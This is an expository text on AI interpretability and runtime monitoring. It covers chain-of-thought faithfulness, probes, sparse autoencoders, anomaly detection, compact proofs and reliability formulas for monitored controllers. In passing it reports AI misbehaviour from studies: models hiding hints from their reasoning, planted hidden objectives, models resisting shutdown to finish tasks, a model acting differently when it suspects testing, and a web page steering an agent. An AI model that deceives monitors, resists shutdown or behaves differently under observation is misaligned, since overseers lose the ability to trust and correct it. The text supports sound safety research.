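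*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests from earlier work for whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and rewording it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or the loss of all the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on what it wrote. If rewording alone changes the answer, something other than the meaning of the text affected it. In that earlier work, larger models were generally more faithful but could still be substantially unfaithful in some contexts.

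Whether a model mentions a hint can depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Its reasoning would therefore have alerted a monitor to most of the bad influences, but would have misled anyone using it to judge whether the model could solve such puzzles unaided. Another study covered in *Lie to Me* found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one type of hint on one benchmark.

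*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint given in the prompt. In its tests on three small and medium-sized models, the hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which could be right or wrong but was never the one the model had chosen before. The analysis covers only the cases in which the model switched to that option. The paper also warns against counting every mention of a hint as honesty, since a model may mention the hint in a final check even if the hint did not influence its reasoning.

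The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to include. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments in favour of option C, and those arguments determine its answer. The written arguments describe a real part of the process, but they leave out why the model looked for them. This omission is serious for a monitor. If a web page has steered the travel agent towards an expensive flight, the user needs to know about the page, however sound the agent's later steps are. *Lie to Me* describes monitorability as a separate measure because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

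### What people do with explanations

A faithful explanation improves safety only if it improves someone's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices using a model that computed a weighted sum of features. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others saw the same predictions along with the whole formula. This explanation was certain to be faithful because the formula was the model itself.

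The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected such mistakes less than people who did not, even though those who saw a formula with only two features were the best at predicting the model's estimates. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the experiment without this effect, participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

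In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than participants who didn't see the message, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The message acted as a novelty warning, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to give such warnings. A real detector would do worse, because the researchers attached their message by hand to exactly the right apartments.

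Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared explanations with confidence estimates. Their participants predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, saw a model's prediction, and chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of the 72 people in the main experiment also saw a well-calibrated confidence estimate, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". Those who saw it followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it about equally often at every confidence level.

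However, people's final answers were no more accurate. On the chosen cases, the model was right 75% of the time and people 65%. The confidence estimate correctly identified doubtful outputs, but people, who were the fallback, did worse than the model even on those, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

In a second experiment, nine people saw Shapley attributions instead. The researchers found no evidence that these helped, although they had reason to expect it, because in an uncertain case no feature may stand out, and seeing this could make people more cautious. With only nine people, they could have missed a modest effect, but people followed the model significantly less with the attributions than with the confidence estimates.

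Larger reviews also find little benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People with an AI system and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people with the AI system alone by 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants), which means that a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people with only the AI system. The gain over the AI system alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. It did not differ significantly between attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals.

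An average effect near zero can result from gains in some conditions and losses in others. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies to test whether feedback, meaning that people learn the right answer after each case, makes a difference. It compared people working with an AI system against the person or the system alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48, which includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the results. If feedback is responsible, the operator of a controller that rarely fails will have little chance to learn from experience and may need practice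 on recorded failures.

Newer experiments with language models show why explanations can do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI system's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations made people slower. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 49.8% of answers right after they saw the AI system's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, but they were more confident than at the start.

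*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a question-answering task, where explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In contrast to Zhang and colleagues' result, the AI system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. Citing evidence may help because people can check it against the question, whereas a heat map or a fluent paragraph of reasoning gives them less to check.

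### Finding faults in development and after accidents

Explanations have a stronger record when engineers use them to improve a system before it enters service. The National Academies committee calls attributions and influential training examples "data debuggers" that engineers can use to find and repair shortcuts. In the wolf example, an engineer who sees heat maps centred on snow can collect pictures of wolves on grass and of other animals in snow. The committee adds that this work, like ordinary debugging, is labour-intensive, and calls for methods that scale better.

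While preparing their study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's formula that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments on which it would fail. Seeing the formula made participants worse at catching such a mistake, but the researchers had time to study the model and could invent apartments to confirm what they suspected.

An imperfect explanation can still be useful in development because engineers can test it by experiment. If a heat map highlights a hospital tag, they can add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify defective networks. A false lead then takes some working time to rule out. For engineers who want to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking inputs that contain the cue and computing the attribution for the class the engineers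 associate with it.

McDermid and colleagues list accident investigators among the people who need explanations, and note that local explanations can be useful after an event as well as during it. An investigator already knows that something went wrong and roughly when. After a crash like the one in Tempe, attributions might show which sensor readings made the system change its classification from a vehicle to a bicycle. The investigator could then alter those readings in a replay and see whether the classification changed.

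While a controller is operating, nobody knows yet whether its current output is wrong, and there may be no time to study it. NASA's flight controller, for example, issued corrections far too quickly for a person to read an explanation of each one. An operator could read explanations only for the few outputs that something else had already flagged.

Software could check the explanations instead, for example by raising a warning when less than half of the attribution for a steering command falls on the runway. The attribution is then another score with a threshold, so engineers have to measure how often the check misses failures and raises false alarms, as they would for any other monitor. It would miss a network that uses the runway pixels but gets the runway's angle wrong. It could also raise false alarms about networks that work properly, since Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps of dog pictures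 highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not use it.

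## Reading the network's internal computation

A landing network can give the right steering command because it has located the runway, or because it has located a row of trees that stood beside the runway in all of its training pictures. The command is the same either way, but the calculation behind it should be different. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the computation inside a trained network. An engineer who understood that computation could reject a network that relies on the trees, since it could steer wrongly if they were removed.

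Engineers can record all of the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for an input. They can also rerun the network with a single change and see what happens, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this comparison in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. However, researchers do not know what the activations mean.

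### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))),

where a is the list of activations. Researchers collect activations for inputs with and without the property, then fit the weights w and the constant b. SAFE, the failure detector for robot policies, is a slightly more elaborate probe.

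A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. A probe might read the weather from the landing network's activations even if the weather has no effect on the steering command.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for meaningful properties without labelled examples. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

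a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and nearly all the f values are zero for any one input. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with few active features. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The features depend on the researchers' choices. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "scientist" feature in a small dictionary can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. The pressure to use few features can also produce odd ones, such as a feature for words that start with E, except "elephant".

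A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers often use activation patching to look for circuits. In Nanda's example, they ask a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, ask it the same about Babe Ruth, and copy the activations of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge.

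Even experiments like this can fit more than one explanation. In a well-known study, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had edited a stored fact. But the altered model also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks the edit left the old fact in place and added a much stronger signal that overrode it.

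### Probes that warn about single outputs

A probe needs so little computation that it can run on every output. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model already performs. Monitoring with another language model might cost 100 times as much as using probes, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview.

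In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs improve on linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The linear probes did better. A classifier that used about 20 SAE features could fit the training examples, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

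Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to one task. They chose conditions in which they expected SAE features to help, such as few examples, wrong labels and data that differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but not consistently. They also seemed promising for finding shortcuts in the training data, but simpler methods gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that an SAE's accuracy at reconstructing activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness for such tasks.

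According to Wiblin's summary, probes recognise harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording of the request got past the model's usual refusals. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests, about ten in eleven of its warnings are false. Because this probe detects harmful intent in requests, an engineer who wants warnings about bad outputs must train the probe on examples of bad outputs, and it may not work on kinds that the examples don't cover.

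*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested how well probes transfer. Researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it named Bob. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts to read the right answer from the models' activations. The models' answers were less accurate on Bob's prompts, but the best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of prompt, and 75% for questions harder than those in its training data.

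A probe trained on one kind of bad behaviour can fail to detect another. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could reliably detect when a model with planted bad behaviour was about to misbehave. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) took a similar probe, trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and tested whether it could detect when a model was using Bob's rules. Its average AUROC was 0.64, and on addition problems it was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The model apparently does not represent a faulty addition rule in the same way as a misconception.

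### Outputs that come from an unusual mechanism

Probes need examples of the property they detect, and engineers may have no examples of the failure they want to detect. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a method that uses only examples of normal behaviour. The method, mechanistic anomaly detection, would warn when a model produces an output for an abnormal reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what they will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. But it might also predict that picture because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras.

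ARC defines the problem using a function f that measures some property of the model's output and a set of trusted inputs on which f has the average E[f]. The task is to determine, for a new input x*, how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in f on the trusted inputs.

Suppose the travel agent scores every flight and books the highest-scoring one. On trusted bookings, the winning score averages 7.5 and comes entirely from how well the flight fits the user's wishes. On a new page, the winning flight scores 8, with 2 points from fit and 6 from a "recommended" label. The total looks ordinary because it is only 0.5 above average, but the usual mechanism contributes 5.5 points less than average and a new one adds 6. A novelty detector might instead flag a page for its unfamiliar layout, even if the agent chose the flight in its usual way.

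These contributions are harder to identify in a network. ARC hoped to explain a complex model's behavior using assumptions that later evidence could overturn. It did not expect to prove why the model behaves as it does. ARC would still have to define these weaker explanations, find them in large models and test whether they apply to a new input.

Researchers can also try statistical shortcuts such as anomaly detection. In a 2023 paper, EleutherAI used probes to summarise each layer's activations, fitted a normal distribution to the results for Alice's easy questions, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of new cases from it. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted without any of Bob's questions.

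This result was too optimistic. In a later update, EleutherAI pointed out that a detector could achieve perfect accuracy by checking which name was in the prompt, so it introduced 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted data used only four of the names that called for correct answers, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. Detection became harder on many of the tasks.

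Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The AUROC varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
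| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Both models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on all three tasks, so there was a difference to detect. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data reached 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, but an engineer would have to choose a detector without knowing which would turn out best. Detectors that also used the unlabelled test cases could do better, with averages of up to 0.94 and 0.79. However, engineers cannot wait to collect such cases when a controller's first failure could be fatal.

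On some questions, the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. The best Mistral detector with access to the test cases had an AUROC of 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on those where the answers differed. This supports the main idea, because the detector could usually distinguish two ways of reaching the same correct answer. However, it may have detected how the model represents the two kinds of name instead of how the model worked out the answer.

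More elaborate features made little difference. Scores from one SAE method correlated at 0.99 with those from the plain activations. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the model affected the output gave somewhat different warnings, but simply combining them with the activations did not improve the results. EleutherAI also tested detectors on images that an attacker had altered. Detectors using the activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance with one built to resist such attacks.

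Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. ARC's theoretical work on it has largely stopped. In a more recent overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers calls anomaly detection an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

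### From an explanation to a proof

A network's behaviour on new inputs is uncertain even if a detector performs well in tests. A proof would remove that uncertainty for every input it covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an understanding of a network's computation to shorten such proofs.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists. The researchers could prove this by running each model on every list, but the length of this brute-force proof grows exponentially with the length of the list, which makes it impractical for realistic inputs.

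The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from its inputs. In these models, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the model copies the numbers with large weights to the output. For the list 10, 20, 30, 63, almost all of the weight falls on 63. For 62, 62, 62, 63, only about 53% of the weight falls on 63, so the task is difficult when the numbers are close.

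Because attention forms an average, a few simple lists can stand in for many complicated ones. Take the list 5, 9, 40, 12. The largest number is 40 and the last is 12. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must be right about this list if it is right about all the lists of four that contain 40, end in 12 and use at most one other number, either 5 or 9. They therefore needed to check only lists with up to three different numbers. This reduced the calculation by a factor of about 4 million:

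| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Further simplifications | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without grouping related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proven figure falls because a shorter proof checks less and must assume the worst about the rest. The last two rows show how understanding can recover some of the loss. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of

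5 + 10y + (−10y + z),

where y is 0 or 1 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. If a proof takes the worst case of each term separately, it gets 5 + 0 − 10.1 = −5.1 and cannot show that the answer is right. Someone who knows that the bracket depends mostly on y can combine the two y terms, which cancel, and prove a margin of at least 4.9.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds when the explanation matched the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of explanations that researchers found in other ways. The test is useful because even explanations of tiny networks can be wrong. Nanda co-wrote a 2023 paper on how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, and two later papers were needed to correct its errors.

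The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is what the researchers call structureless noise, the many small effects that an explanation leaves out because they follow no recognisable pattern. Suppose 10,000 such effects each change the output by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 1, but without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When the researchers simplified each of several matrices in the transformers and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful about accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

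A proof also needs a specification and a description of the inputs. These are easy to write for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but not for one that processes images from a landing camera.

### Larger networks

Later work has not removed these obstacles, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). A method by Hadad and colleagues finds circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a region of inputs, but like the proofs by Gross and colleagues, it still works only on small models.

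One response is to build networks that are easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to test claims about circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program or whether every connection in it is necessary. A failed check can produce a counterexample, as in Tacchella's verification method. The paper does not aim to verify arbitrary language models. When circuits found in existing models were unsuitable, the researchers built ones they could verify.

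*BlockCert* (2025) analyzes TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. It extracts a simplified version of each block of the network and uses a theorem to bound the combined error. A proof-checking program has confirmed the theorem, but each block's error is measured on a set of prompts, so the bound can be wrong for other prompts.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about a model's attention that hold under all small changes to one input. An engineer could prove, for example, that the same few words keep the largest attention weights. Such a proof makes an explanation of a single output more trustworthy, but it does not establish that the output is right. The local robustness properties used in verification competitions have the same limitation.

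Greenspan and colleagues hope to deal with the noise directly by adapting renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different scales. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, because the details average out in a known way. Greenspan and colleagues want tools that similarly simplify a network and bound the influence of the details they discard. If this worked, it would supply the missing reason why small errors do not build up. So far it is a research agenda, and one of its aims is "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when such details can be ignored. A diagnostic would be much less useful in a safety case than a guarantee.

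ARC has given up on strict proofs and now tries to use a model's weights to estimate how often it will fail, without waiting for failures to occur. Suppose a disaster requires three parts to fail at once, and each fails one time in 1,000. An engineer who assumes the failures are independent can multiply the rates to put the risk at 10⁻⁹, while testing would take billions of trials. The estimate is far too low, however, if the parts tend to fail together.

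ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. This result holds on average over networks with random weights, but training gives weights a structure that can make the usual independence assumptions wrong. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms during training and use it to correct the estimates. An ARC researcher says the organization does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. If the approach succeeded, it could estimate how likely rare failures are, which testing cannot do, though without the certainty of a proof.

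### How much understanding to aim for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was optimistic about interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei wanted developers to use interpretability mainly as an independent test of models trained by other methods. He reasoned that a good scan result would mean less if training had also optimised for it, just as a good exam result means less if the questions were used in lessons.

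Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to discover it. Wiblin's summary lists the success of teams that used sparse autoencoders among the field's main achievements. The exercise shows that these tools can help people find a flaw. But the researchers had planted the flaw and the teams knew it existed, so we cannot infer from the result how often an audit would miss a naturally occurring flaw that nobody suspects.

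Nanda once hoped for nearly complete understanding of models but has become more sceptical. He now expects a "high chance of medium big deal" rather than a low chance of an enormous one. He considers current models too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and he does not think any other method can guarantee it either. Wiblin suggested one reason, which is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda therefore wants to combine interpretability with several other safeguards.

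Experience with simple methods also influenced Nanda. In one case, language models resisted being shut down before they had finished some maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to complete the task. When he changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, they stopped resisting. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the approach Nanda's team has since adopted. Researchers choose a measurable task related to safety, try simple methods such as probes or reading the model's reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

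Partial understanding can be valuable. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds 90% of such flaws without false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1.1%. As with novelty detectors, however, researchers can measure the 90% detection rate only on flaws they know about.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and think it could widen as models grow. They also consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most, those that behavioural tests do not catch well. The risks they list of relying on interpretability include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

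Developers already report some interpretability results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests at its release. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that were associated with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them and reran the tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this work as a case where simple changes to the activations worked better than complex methods.

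Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, uses interpretability to investigate cases during training in which the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing a different one. SAE features suggestive of distress were active in these passages. Both cards rely mainly on tests of behaviour and use such findings as a supplement. The findings help to explain behaviour that the researchers had already noticed, and the Sonnet experiment also exposed a weakness in the tests themselves, but neither kind of finding provides a bound on the problems that nobody noticed.

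## How much a warning adds to a safety argument

A safety case has to state how often the system will still fail with its warnings and fallback in place. Suppose the controller fails on a share p of demands, the monitor misses a share m of those failures, and the fallback fails after a share h of the correct warnings. The remaining failure rate is then

p × (m + (1 − m) × h).

If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the monitor misses 10% of the failures and the fallback fails in 1% of handovers, the rate is 10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.1 in 10,000. The warnings make the system about nine times safer. Other values give:

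| Failures missed | Fallback fails after a correct warning | Failures left per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1% | 505 |
| 10% | 1% | 109 |
| 10% | Never | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 20 |
| None | 1% | 10 |

When the monitor misses 10% of failures, improving the fallback hardly helps. If the miss rate is 1%, the monitor and the fallback contribute about equally to the remaining failures.

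The formula leaves out handovers after false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, failures during those handovers would nearly double the 109.

### Shared blind spots

The rate m is the share of the controller's own failures that the monitor misses. Real failures are rare, so engineers may be tempted to measure m in some other way. For example, they could take recordings of random landings, replace the controller's command with a wrong one, and count how often the monitor notices. Suppose the true rates are:

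| Weather | Share of landings | Controller gives a wrong command | Monitor misses a wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | Never | 0.5% of the time |
| Fog | 1% | 10% of the time | 50% of the time |

The controller fails once in 1,000 landings, always in fog, where the monitor misses half of the failures. The true rate of undetected failures is therefore one in 2,000 landings. But the monitor misses only about 1% of planted errors, because nearly all the planted errors fall on clear days. Engineers who multiply this miss rate by the controller's failure rate will expect only one undetected failure in 100,000 landings.

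*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula for two channels, meaning components that can each bring the system to a safe state. The chance that both fail on a random demand is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the fog example, the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00049. Experiments with separately written programs have repeatedly shown that engineers cannot assume the programs fail independently. A second program can still improve reliability a great deal on average, but assessors cannot infer from that average how much it improves a particular system.

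A learned monitor and its controller may share other weaknesses besides difficulty with the same demands. A monitor trained on the same data as the controller has the same gaps. One that reads the controller's activations cannot use information that the controller never extracted from the camera image. A monitor that depends on a car's main perception system also misses any pedestrian that system misses. Designers can give the monitor its own sensors, or a simpler perception system that detects objects without classifying them and keeps the car well away from each one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to improve safety, but see no feasible way to validate that the two systems fail independently.

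The covariance can also be negative. A radar that works as well in fog as in sunshine may be most useful where a camera-based controller fails. Measuring m on the controller's real failures accounts for covariance of either sign, but the result holds only for that version of the controller, because a retrained network may fail on different inputs. This is a problem for a company whose travel agent runs on someone else's language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the model's owner may update it without notice, so the company cannot freeze the system it assessed.

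### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which assessors can multiply two small probabilities. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the software has no faults, so assessors required only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup channel is hard-wired and does much less, so assessors might believe that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran.

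Let pA be the chance that the main channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that the backup, B, is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of a system failure is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from demand to demand. Given pA and pB, a failure of A on one demand therefore does not change the chance that B is imperfect.
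4. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most pA × pB.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and assessors are 99% confident that B is perfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This multiplication remains valid even if some demands are difficult for both A and B, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Both figures are still judgements, and one mistake can make both too optimistic. For instance, if the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, they may have built both channels to the wrong requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults the channels share, which gives C + pA × pB, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C. In the example, this doubles the bound to 1 in 50,000, and further work on B could at best halve it.

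The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex controller. In that case, a term for failures of shared parts, such as sensors, replaces C. Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make this term small, and they regard a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection as a modest claim for such a monitor. If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the system would then fail at most once in a million demands, not counting failures from shared parts or the fallback.

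### Whether a learned monitor qualifies

This argument does not help with a typical learned monitor. If tests have shown that the monitor misses some failures, it is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA. Adding the monitor then doesn't lower the bound, even if it catches nine failures in ten.

The code that compares a confidence estimate with a threshold may well be perfect, but low confidence is an unreliable sign of error. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish the correctness of a monitor from how well the property it checks indicates the event that matters. The second varies between demands, so engineers have to assess it "as reliability, not perfection".

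Two Airbus incidents illustrate the distinction. In 1997, a monitor on an A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its specification and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

On an A340, the fuel management computers malfunctioned, and the tanks feeding the engines ran low although other tanks held plenty. A separate monitor checked the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

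Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement of perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its chance of failing on a demand is below some very small number ε. If pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the system's failure rate is at most

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

If a reactor makes about 100 demands on its protection system in 50 years, and the probability of failure per demand, ε, is 10⁻⁴, the chance of no failure in that period is 99%. Successful tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection more easily than in perfection. In the worst case, even an endless run of successes does not make perfection more credible, because a system with a tiny failure rate would be just as likely to produce the same run.

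A learned monitor could in principle be quasi-perfect, but ε would have to be below 10⁻⁹ to support a target of 10⁻⁹ in this way. Engineers would need something other than testing to justify that value.

Some learned controllers can have a guard with no learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Goodloe makes the same point about such a boundary, but adds that no runtime check can establish whether a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat.

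If a conventional guard is possible but crude, a learned monitor can make it more tolerable by reducing how often it has to act. Nuclear plants place a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown, which keeps most disturbances from reaching the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly propose putting a learned safety layer in front of conventional emergency braking in cars. If the learned layer handles 90% of the hazards, the car brakes hard a tenth as often. The safety case depends on the emergency brake, so underestimating the learned layer's miss rate mainly leads to more sudden stops than expected. However, the brake has to cover the relevant hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that forward collisions are only one kind of accident.

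### The testing burden returns

If the system has no guard that may be perfect, engineers have to measure m, the fraction of the controller's failures that the monitor misses. Suppose that warnings alone must reduce the controller's failure rate from one in 1,000 demands to one in 10⁹. Even if the fallback never fails, the monitor must miss fewer than one failure in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this at the 95% level takes about 3 million failures with no misses. Since the controller fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting that many failures takes about 3 billion demands. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million failures.

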